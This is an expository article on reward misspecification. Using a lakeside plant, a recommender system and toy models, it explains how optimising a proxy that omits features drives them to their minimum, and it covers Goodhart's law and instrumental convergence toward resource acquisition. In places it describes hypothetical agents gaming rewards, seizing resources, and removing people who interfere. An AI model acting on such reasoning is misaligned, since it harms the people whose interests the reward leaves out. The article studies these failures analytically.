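# What a strong optimiser does to the parts of the world its reward leaves out

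## Rewards that describe only part of the world

In artificial intelligence, a reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and its learning or planning algorithm looks for behaviour that earns high numbers. Designers use reward functions most directly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The reward stands in for what the designer wants, but it nearly always leaves out part of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call this mismatch "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game. The program found that it could score well by circling a group of targets, and it never finished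 the race.

Their explanation comes from the economics of contracts. When a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither party means the promise to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the contract states no exceptions. Contracts have such gaps because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons: the designers did not think of something, judged it not worth the engineering effort, or had no way to put it in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Some gaps are deliberate, since a designer may start with a rough reward and plan to revise it. More careful drafting therefore helps, but it is unlikely to close every gap.

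### True utility, proxy and scope

Suppose an AI agent runs a manufacturing plant beside a lake, and its reward is the plant's output in tonnes per day. People nearby fish in the lake, drink from it and enjoy the view, but the reward doesn't depend on any of this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a formal description of such cases, which Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, takes up and revises. They describe a state of the world by n numbers, s₁ to sₙ, one for each feature: the plant's output, the water level, the stock of trout and so on. Two functions then assign values to states:

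true utility: u(s₁, …, sₙ)

proxy: û(s₁, …, sₖ), with k < n

True utility ranks states of the world by everything the designer or the affected people care about. The proxy is the simpler objective the agent has. The scope of a reward is the set of features its value depends on, here s₁ to sₖ. An unmentioned attribute is a feature outside that scope that affects true utility, such as the trout. The number of pebbles on the lake bed is also outside the scope, but it isn't an unmentioned attribute because nobody cares about it.

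True utility is an idealisation. Nobody has to be able to write it down, and anyone who could would give it to the agent. But it presupposes some way of weighing one person's interests against another's, a large problem that Neth sets aside. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that no coherent measure of social welfare follows from people's assessments of their own welfare alone. The model also assumes that the agent maximises some utility function, which Neth acknowledges is controversial for AI systems.

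Optimisation strength is how close an agent gets to the best achievable value of its objective. If the site can yield at most 1,000 tonnes a day, an agent that reaches 990 is a stronger optimiser than one that reaches 600. Strength in this sense takes more than good planning, since an agent that controls a single valve may plan perfectly and still end far below what the site allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the limiting case, "complete optimization", in which the proxy approaches its highest value over all feasible states. Neth warns that results about this limit don't establish how fast an agent approaches it.

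### Four meanings of "outside the scope"

In ordinary speech, to call the lake "outside the scope" of the agent's work could mean any of four things:

- The reward does not depend on it. With output held fixed, the agent earns the same whether the lake contains trout or not.
- The agent cannot affect it. The plant has no influence on the rain that feeds the lake.
- The agent's model of the world omits it. The control software has a variable for the temperature of incoming water and none for fish.
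- The agent has no authorisation to touch it. A permit forbids pumping once the lake falls below a certain level.

An agent's reward can easily leave out things that the agent controls, predicts or has instructions about. An agent might control the lake completely, predict the fate of every trout in it and have orders to leave it alone, while its reward depends only on tonnes.

Neth notes that a lack of control might keep an optimiser from driving unmentioned features down, but that it would be unwise to count on this. Ignorance can help or harm, since an agent with no concept of fish cannot plan to exploit them but also cannot take care to avoid killing them. As for authorisation, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and custom supply unwritten terms. An agent guided only by its reward does not get those terms automatically.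 The permit restrains it if a violation lowers its reward, or if something physically stops the pumps.

A more capable agent tends to have more control over its surroundings and a better model of them, so any safety that came from its weakness or ignorance shrinks. Greater capability does not make the reward cover more of the world. From here on, something is "outside the scope" if the reward does not depend on it.

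### Kinds of proxy

A proxy can go wrong even when it leaves nothing out. Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy. A subset proxy depends on some of the features in true utility and ignores the others, a second kind has the right features but the wrong weights, and a third only correlates with the goal.

A reward with the wrong weights can still limit what the agent sacrifices. Suppose true utility is output plus three times the trout stock, but the designer, who does not know the weights, rewards output plus trout. The agent will sacrifice too many fish, but it will give up a unit of trout only if it gains more than one unit of output. The people by the lake would require more than three. Under a subset proxy that counts only output, the agent would sacrifice all the trout for any gain in output, however small.

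With a correlated proxy, the designer cares about one thing but rewards another that has tended to go along with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case from language models, where longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. A model that optimises for length then produces longer answers with no gain in quality. The reward had always left out what the designer cared about, but this was hard to notice while the correlation held.

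Neth thinks subset proxies deserve separate study because they arise naturally from the limits of measurement. For example, a reward may count tonnes but leave out a view because the view is harder to measure. The best-known formal result also applies to subset proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, when all features compete for the same resources and optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Neth observes that the proof extends to correlated proxies. In practice, a reward may well have all three faults at once.

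### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the failure of proxies under pressure. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It describes a regulator who has a goal and acts on a metric.

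- Regressional: selecting for a high metric also selects for error in the metric, so the goal comes out lower than the metric suggests.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into unusual states, where the familiar relation between metric and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention changes the causal connection between metric and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, acts in a way that breaks the relation.

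*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise because a real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. Its example of the regressional kind of Goodhart's law is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal kind with a planner who chooses a windmill site for its wind speed and may build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

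Incomplete scope is a defect in the metric, and optimisation can turn it into a loss through more than one mechanism. The closest entry in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is what they call an ignored additional cause, where the goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. In their simple model, the goal varies around the sum of the metric and a missing factor X. If X is distributed like the error the regulator already expected, it adds noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If X is distributed differently, or has nonlinear effects, the failure is extremal.

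The lake can go from a case of noise to a case of extremal failure as the plant's output rises. At modest output, the trout have good and bad years for reasons that have little to do with tonnes, so a designer who looks at the records sees scatter. Near maximum output, the trout and the cooling system may need the same water. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Neth adds that old correlations should fail at this point because the optimiser is drawing resources away from everything the proxy omits.

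Manheim and Garrabrant's "cobra effect" also fits. It is named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the version most like the lake example, an agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. A water level that didn't change while the engineers were writing the reward is one such cause. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this mechanism as adversarial, though the agent doesn't have to be hostile and only needs an objective that differs from the regulator's.

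None of this determines how large the loss will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous discrepancies are not especially rare, the metric is negatively correlated with the goal among the top-scoring options. For a subset proxy, the discrepancy comes from the omitted features, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how far those features can fall and whether they fall furthest in the states where the proxy is highest.

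### Russell's remark about unconstrained variables

In a 2014 comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much.

"Unconstrained" here means that the objective gives the optimiser no reason to hold the variable near any particular value. Physical limits still apply. Suppose that each centimetre of water pumped from the lake adds a little to output. If the water level had some weight in the reward, the agent would stop pumping when the loss from lowering the lake another centimetre equalled the gain from the extra output. Without that weight, the agent keeps pumping until more water no longer helps or the lake is empty.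 Even a small gain per centimetre can therefore push the level to an extreme. *Edge instantiation* gives an example in which size is the free variable. The solution with the most smiling faces has the smallest possible faces, because more of them fit.

Russell wrote "often", and the qualification matters. A variable with no bearing on the objective feels no pressure in either direction. The kind of target matters too, as *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues. An agent that must make as many widgets as possible gains from taking control of the world. An agent that must make exactly 15 seems able to do an ordinary job and stop. But suppose its reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and chance events disturb production. Its expected reward is then

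−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

An average of 15 brings the last term to zero. The agent can still reduce the variance by building excess capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing anyone who might interfere. The incentive to do so weakens as the variance approaches zero, so a small penalty for drastic measures, which the reward currently lacks, might be enough to cancel it.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. The objection has some force, since an agent that is unsure how its cooling system will respond has good reason not to drain the lake overnight. But this caution protects only the agent's output. A mistake about the trout doesn't lower its reward, so uncertainty about the trout doesn't restrain it.

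### Three outcomes for the lake

A reward that depends only on output is compatible with at least three outcomes. In all of them, the agent is indifferent to the lake, meaning that for a given output, its utility is the same whatever state the lake is in.

The agent may ignore the lake, perhaps because air cools the machinery just as well and nothing in or around the water helps or hinders production. The trout then live as they did before the plant opened.

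Or the agent may drain the lake for cooling. A shared constraint is a limit that means increasing one feature reduces another. Here the limit is on water, because water that boils off in a cooling tower is no longer in the lake. Pumping is an instrumental action, which the agent takes for what it makes possible later and not for its own value.

The agent may also warm the lake and dam it. Here the cooling system returns all the water it takes, but hotter, and a dam keeps the supply steady through dry summers. The lake is at least as full as before, so an inspector who checked only the amount of water would find nothing wrong, but the trout cannot live in warm water and the old shoreline is gone. The warming is a side effect, a change outside the reward's scope that the agent causes without aiming at it. The dam is instrumental, because a steady supply protects output.

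## How competition for shared resources drives down what is not mentioned

When the agent drains the lake, the trout die because they and the cooling towers need the same water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of competition and prove in a few lines that it drives unmentioned attributes to their lowest values. It is harder to tell whether the model's assumptions fit the world, and whether the outcome is as bad for people as it sounds.

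### The model

As before, true utility u depends on all n attributes and the proxy û on only k of them. Both are strictly increasing, meaning each rises whenever one of its attributes rises and the others stay fixed. More of every attribute is therefore better, so the model has to represent pollution by its opposite, clean water.

Two kinds of limit apply:

- **The shared constraint.** A state is feasible only if C(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ 0. Roughly, C measures how far a state's demand for resources exceeds the supply, so a negative value means that there is something to spare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything uses up more of the supply.
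- **The lower bounds.** Each attribute has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A trout stock, for example, cannot fall below zero.

The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat it as a black box. They assume complete optimisation but don't specify the route, so their results hold for any algorithm that gets that far. The basic model also has no uncertainty in it, and people do nothing after they choose the proxy. (If they can revise the proxy along the way, or make the agent hold the unmentioned attributes constant, they can avoid the losses.)

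### Why unmentioned attributes end at their minimum

Theorem 1 applies when an agent optimises a continuous, strictly increasing proxy that depends on only some of the n attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the plant's agent has settled on a final state in which some trout survive. Removing one kilogram of trout would leave the proxy unchanged, because it depends only on output. It would also lower C, which is strictly increasing in every attribute, freeing resources. Because C is continuous, the agent could use these resources to raise output at least slightly without breaking the constraint, and this would raise the proxy. An agent that gets as close as possible to the best value of the proxy would therefore not have settled on the original state. The same argument applies to any other unmentioned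 attribute above its lower bound.

But the theorem requires a final state, and there might not be one if output could grow forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that the final state, if there is one, might even be the best one for people.

### A worked example: the recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses which content to show a website's users. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the page's limited space by capping the sum of the squares of the attributes at 100. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of that 100 than the last.

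Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell computed the result, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It also eventually fell for every other pair of attributes they tried as a proxy.

The numbers in the following table are an illustrative calculation, not taken from the paper. The calculation assumes a proxy equal to revenue plus engagement quality, a lower bound of zero for every attribute, and an agent that uses up spare resources before it takes any from diversity or well-being.

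| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Sum of squares | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 5 | 58 | 4 | 14 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 100 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, 42 of the 100 units of resource are idle. The agent can raise revenue and engagement quality to 5 without taking resources from anything else, and true utility rises to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, the agent can raise the proxy further only by reducing diversity and well-being.

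Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a measure that explains the turn. The sensitivity of an attribute is

(∂u/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or roughly how much true utility a small extra amount of resource buys if it goes to attribute i. In this example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, the sensitivity of revenue is 0.25 and that of diversity is 0.1, so the proxy happens to send resources where they do the most good. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1. By (7, 7, 1, 1) a unit of resource buys only 0.07 of true utility as revenue and 0.5 as diversity. The agent still moves resources to revenue, since diversity counts for nothing in the proxy.

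Most of the loss in true utility comes as the proxy nears its maximum. When the proxy is at 12, 85% of its maximum, true utility is only half a unit below its peak. Over the last one per cent of the proxy, from 14 to 14.1, true utility falls by almost two units. A moderately strong optimiser would have done well here, and anyone judging the proxy by its results would have had little warning of the loss under stronger optimisation. This pattern comes from the curved constraint, though, and the losses could occur elsewhere under a different one.

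Utility ends slightly higher than it started, at 14.1 compared with 14. If diversity had started at 6 instead of 5, the initial utility would have been 15, and the same end state would have been a loss. So even complete optimisation of a subset proxy can leave people better off if their initial utility was low enough.

### Attributes that do not use the shared resource

The proof of Theorem 1 depends mainly on the fact that lowering an unmentioned attribute frees resources the agent can use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive this from the assumption that C increases in every attribute.

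Suppose the people by the lake also care about an old chapel on the hill, and that water is the only thing that limits the plant. The chapel's collapse would give the plant no more water, so C doesn't depend on the chapel and the agent gains nothing by running it down. The chapel therefore doesn't face the steady pressure that pushes the trout to zero. But if vibration from the pumps cracks its walls, the agent's reward stays the same, so the agent has no reason to prevent the damage.

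An optimiser also gains nothing by reducing an unmentioned attribute if that attribute and the proxy draw on separate budgets. If a shortage of ore limited the plant's output and a shortage of water limited the trout, killing the trout would yield no ore. The theorem applies only when a resource can move from the unmentioned attribute to something in the proxy. If the plant ran out of building land as well as water, the chapel's plot would be such a resource.

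An attribute left out of the reward can also help increase the proxy. If algae clog the cooling pipes, clear water makes production easier, so the agent has a reason to keep the lake clear even though its reward depends only on tonnes. In the model, C would then fall as clarity rises, which the assumption rules out. The agent would keep the lake clear only as long as clear water remained useful for production.

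### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists had studied this competition decades earlier, with an employee's attention as the scarce resource. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills being tested.

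In the simplest version of the model, a teacher finds an hour of work equally tiring whether it goes to basic skills or to creative thinking. If only the hours spent on basic skills earn a bonus, a teacher who responds to the bonus puts every hour into basic skills, even if they have nothing against creative thinking.

Tasks can also compete less completely, or help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. Let B₁ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. Let d be the amount of effort on creative thinking that a teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when the teacher puts some effort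 into both, the best bonus for test scores has the same sign as

B₁ − d × B₂

When teaching basic skills and teaching creative thinking are substitutes, d is positive, which lowers the best bonus. If d is large enough, the bonus should be zero or negative, however accurately the tests measure basic skills. When the two are complements, d is negative and the best bonus is larger, because practice in basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach.

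In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-repair example, a homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, and that the contractor will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. The contractor then doesn't mind how those hours are divided between punctuality and care, and can follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to neglect care entirely, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk.

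Fast-food chains show a similar pattern. Franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, but a manager with a bonus for sales might let the restaurant run down. The pattern fits the theory, though other explanations could too.

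Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the small accommodations to other drivers that keep traffic moving. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies the multitask theory to AI systems, on the grounds that the structure of their performance metrics is unusually transparent.

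The comparison between employees and AI agents has limits. A teacher who neglects creative thinking fails to add something, whereas the plant takes water that the trout were already using. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases, in which workers on piece rates abuse the machines they share, is closer to the lake. Their remedy of a fixed wage may not work for AI agents, however. It works for the contractor because people will do some work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to divide it, but a program that learns only from its reward can learn nothing from a constant one.

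### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not establish whether people mind the final state. Neth gives an example in which they should welcome it. With the labels exchanged, the example has two features, x and y, with the constraint x + y ≤ 5. True utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x. The agent gains a unit of x for each unit of y it gives up, and a unit of x is worth twice as much to people, so they would drive y to its minimum themselves.

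Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 separates such cases from those in which the loss has no limit. Each level of true utility defines a set of states, those that satisfy C ≤ 0 and are at least that good. If this set is compact for every level, and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any subset proxy will eventually bring true utility down to or below any chosen level. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, then there is a subset proxy that an agent can optimise completely without true utility staying below that level.

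A set in this kind of space is compact if it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. For the set here, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction must either exceed the available resources or make the world worse than the chosen level. Because the definition ignores the lower bounds, the set in the example with x + y ≤ 5 is not compact. An agent could exchange y for x forever, and true utility would keep rising.

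Neth also has an example where compactness holds. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is again x. If y cannot fall below 0, the agent drives y to 0, and x and true utility both reach about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the agent drives it there, but x rises to only 4.32 and true utility falls to about −5.7. The agent gains 0.07 from the change, while people lose almost 10. With a lower bound of −100, the agent would gain hardly any more, and true utility would be about −96.

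This happens because the returns to the proxy shrink while the losses continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds when three conditions are met: u and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero; and each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resource. The second condition is a form of diminishing returns, which is plausible for many things people value. For example, the millionth tonne of output probably matters less to them than the first.

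The recommender example cannot show an unlimited loss. The sum of squares increases with diversity only while diversity is positive. Below zero, reducing diversity would use more resources, which contradicts the assumption about C. The example fits the model only if zero is the lower bound, in which case true utility stops falling at about 14.1.

### Neth's objections and alternatives

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of when proxies do harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

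Compactness is too weak to guarantee that optimisation leaves people worse off. It holds under the earlier constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with a lower bound of 0 for both features, yet optimising x from (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. In Neth's words, "The lower bound rescues us". Starting from (3, 3), the same optimisation lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. Theorem 2 covers the case where the lower bound is low enough, which it may not be.

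The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. If no state can be worse than −50, then every state that satisfies C ≤ 0 is at least that good. C only limits how high the attributes can go, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps true utility between 0 and 1 without changing how states are ranked. The agent does exactly what it did before and people still end up far from their best state, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

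This second objection is only partly a criticism of the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show when losses can be arbitrarily large, and a utility function with a lowest value makes that impossible. But a condition that depends on how one assigns numbers to states isn't much use for judging whether people end up worse off.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
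- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the agent's final state isn't the best one for people. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. A good bargain would be unlikely to leave every party outside the proxy with nothing. Actual Balance has the stronger implication that optimisation will eventually make things worse than they were at the start. The rationale is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so no gain in the proxy could make up for the complete loss of some feature outside it.

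Both conditions also require less of the utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others, not on how much better they are.

In the recommender example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Actual Balance fails from both starting points above. If diversity alone falls to zero, the other three attributes can each rise to 5.77, giving a true utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting 14 or 15. Yet the agent that starts from 15 ends up lower, at 14.1, because it sacrifices well-being as well. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. Harm would also follow from the weaker condition that every feasible state with all the unmentioned features at their minimum is worse than the present one.

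Whether either version holds in a given case is an empirical question. Either seems plausible for a town that has clean water, quiet streets and a healthy lake, but less so for a town in a famine with a proxy that counts food. The lower bounds also matter, because if a reserve protects half the trout, the stock can fall only to half its present level, and people might accept that loss in exchange for enough output.

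Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the agent's final state. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. In the recommender example, ideal proxy loss is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9. Actual proxy loss is about −0.1 (a small gain) when the starting utility is 14, and about 0.9 when it is 15. A designer can use ideal proxy loss to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. In this example, finding and maximising true utility is better than using the proxy if doing so uses up less than about 5.9 units of utility. The rule is hard to apply because a designer who could calculate the loss would already know a good deal about true utility. The definitions also assume that the proxy has a single best state.

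### A proxy that names every attribute

If omission causes the damage, a designer might try to list everything that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a 2026 Dovetail Research paper by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, examines what would happen if the designer succeeded. It studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute in true utility but may trade one for another at the wrong rate.

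Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible values of the attributes are bounded, some tradeoff proxy drives true utility to a given level or below, in the limit of optimising power, exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility that low. An optimiser of such a proxy ends up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering another. For every state on the frontier, Cross and colleagues show how to construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and is highest at that state. Even a proxy that omits nothing can therefore be highest at the worst state on the frontier.

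In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients mean fewer meals on the same budget. One possible proxy always increases with satisfaction for a given number of meals, but it is highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

The recommender example shows how much the size of the error in the weights matters. (These figures are again illustrative.) Suppose the proxy names all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality twice the weight they should have. The agent ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where true utility is 19, one unit below the maximum. If the proxy instead gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each other attribute, true utility ends at 10.3, which is lower than the 14.1 reached when the proxy left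 out diversity and well-being. A complete list with roughly correct weights helps a great deal in this case, but completeness alone guarantees very little, since even the state (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) is on the Pareto frontier.

The harm from a wrong proxy also depends on the shape of the resource constraint. Cross and colleagues consider a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the agent keeps some of both attributes, and true utility is 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. If the limit is a + b ≤ 10, the agent reduces a to zero, and true utility is 10 out of a possible 20. When resources move between attributes at a constant rate, moderately wrong weights can have the same effect as leaving an attribute out of the proxy.

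A tradeoff proxy is less likely to produce the worst feasible state. For it to do so, the feasible set must contain a state that, compared with any other feasible state, is better in at least one attribute and worse in at least one other. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural.

Cross and colleagues also ask whether designers could catch a bad proxy by comparing it with human judgements. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's proxy gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. This proxy passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and a strong optimiser then chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, some such proxy exists however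 strict the test, as long as the test tolerates any disagreement at all. The proof takes people's own value function and adds, at the worst state, a spike so narrow that random checks will almost always miss it.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this spike is artificial and that they have shown only that bad proxies exist. To estimate how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training can produce. One candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Choosing a different language can make a catastrophic proxy as probable or improbable as one likes.

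## Why an agent takes resources from regions it does not care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box and study only the state it reaches. An older argument reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the agent's plans. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival, better technology and more resources because they help with so many different goals.

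The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The AI's goal has nothing to do with the planet, but more hardware would speed up its search for a proof.

Under stated assumptions, there is a simple proof that an agent indifferent to a region will take whatever it can use from it, as the plant's agent does when it drains the lake. This is easy to confuse with the broader and much more controversial claim that agents with most possible goals will gather resources or power.

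### Regions, actions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) build a model to test the narrow claim. They first answer the worry that nobody can predict what a very intelligent agent will do. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program cannot predict its next move, but can predict that it will win. Similarly, we may be able to predict that an agent will gather resources without knowing how it will do so.

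The model divides the universe into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state:

next sᵢ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions before it acts. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Each action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. The agent's stock for the next step is whatever comes back plus anything it held in reserve. Resources include energy, matter and technology, since a machine makes new actions possible. Regions can affect one another only through resources.

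The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

U is the agent's own objective, so it corresponds to the proxy and not to true utility. It depends only on the universe's final state. The agent picks a plan that maximises U. Here, the agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant.

Three more definitions are needed for the theorems:

- A null action yields no resources beyond those the agent put in.
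- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources it used, and at least one step yields something new.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to build them. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires each step to return what it used. Using a pump would qualify if it came back from the lake undamaged, along with some water.

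A null action gives the agent nothing usable, but it can still change a region a great deal. For example, an agent might dye a lake purple.

### When some plans interfere, and when all of them do

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems, which are separate from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems with the same numbers.

- Theorem 1: suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources some optimal plan leaves spare. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
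- Theorem 2: suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply what it needs to do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 3: the conclusion of Theorem 2 also holds for an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state can make to its utility.

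The proof of Theorem 1 starts with an optimal plan that gets nothing from the region and adds the cheap lunch to it. The other regions end up as before, and the agent is indifferent to this one, so the new plan is also optimal. For Theorem 2, some plan that includes the cheap lunch does better in the other regions than any plan that takes nothing from this one, so every optimal plan takes resources from this one.

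The difference between "some" and "every" affects how easily the agent can be deterred from draining the lake. If the lake's water would not raise output at all, draining the lake and leaving it alone are equally good for the agent. Theorem 1 then gives no reason to expect the agent to drain the lake, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't, and a tiny penalty for pumping would make leaving the lake alone the better choice. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the agent strictly gains from the lake's resources, so the penalty would have to outweigh that gain.

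None of the theorems determines how much the agent takes. One action that yields one bucket of water would satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2.

### A four-bit example

To show how far the agent might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight, added up over all regions.

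Suppose two regions have four bits each. Region h, where people live, starts as 1011. Region a starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from the rules of the Bit Universe.

If h has a weight of 0 and the agent spares it, all the energy must come from a. The agent burns two of a's bits and uses the energy to set the other two to 1, for a utility of 2. If it burns all of h instead, it has four units of energy, which it uses to turn a into 1111, for a utility of 4. Every optimal plan therefore burns all of h.

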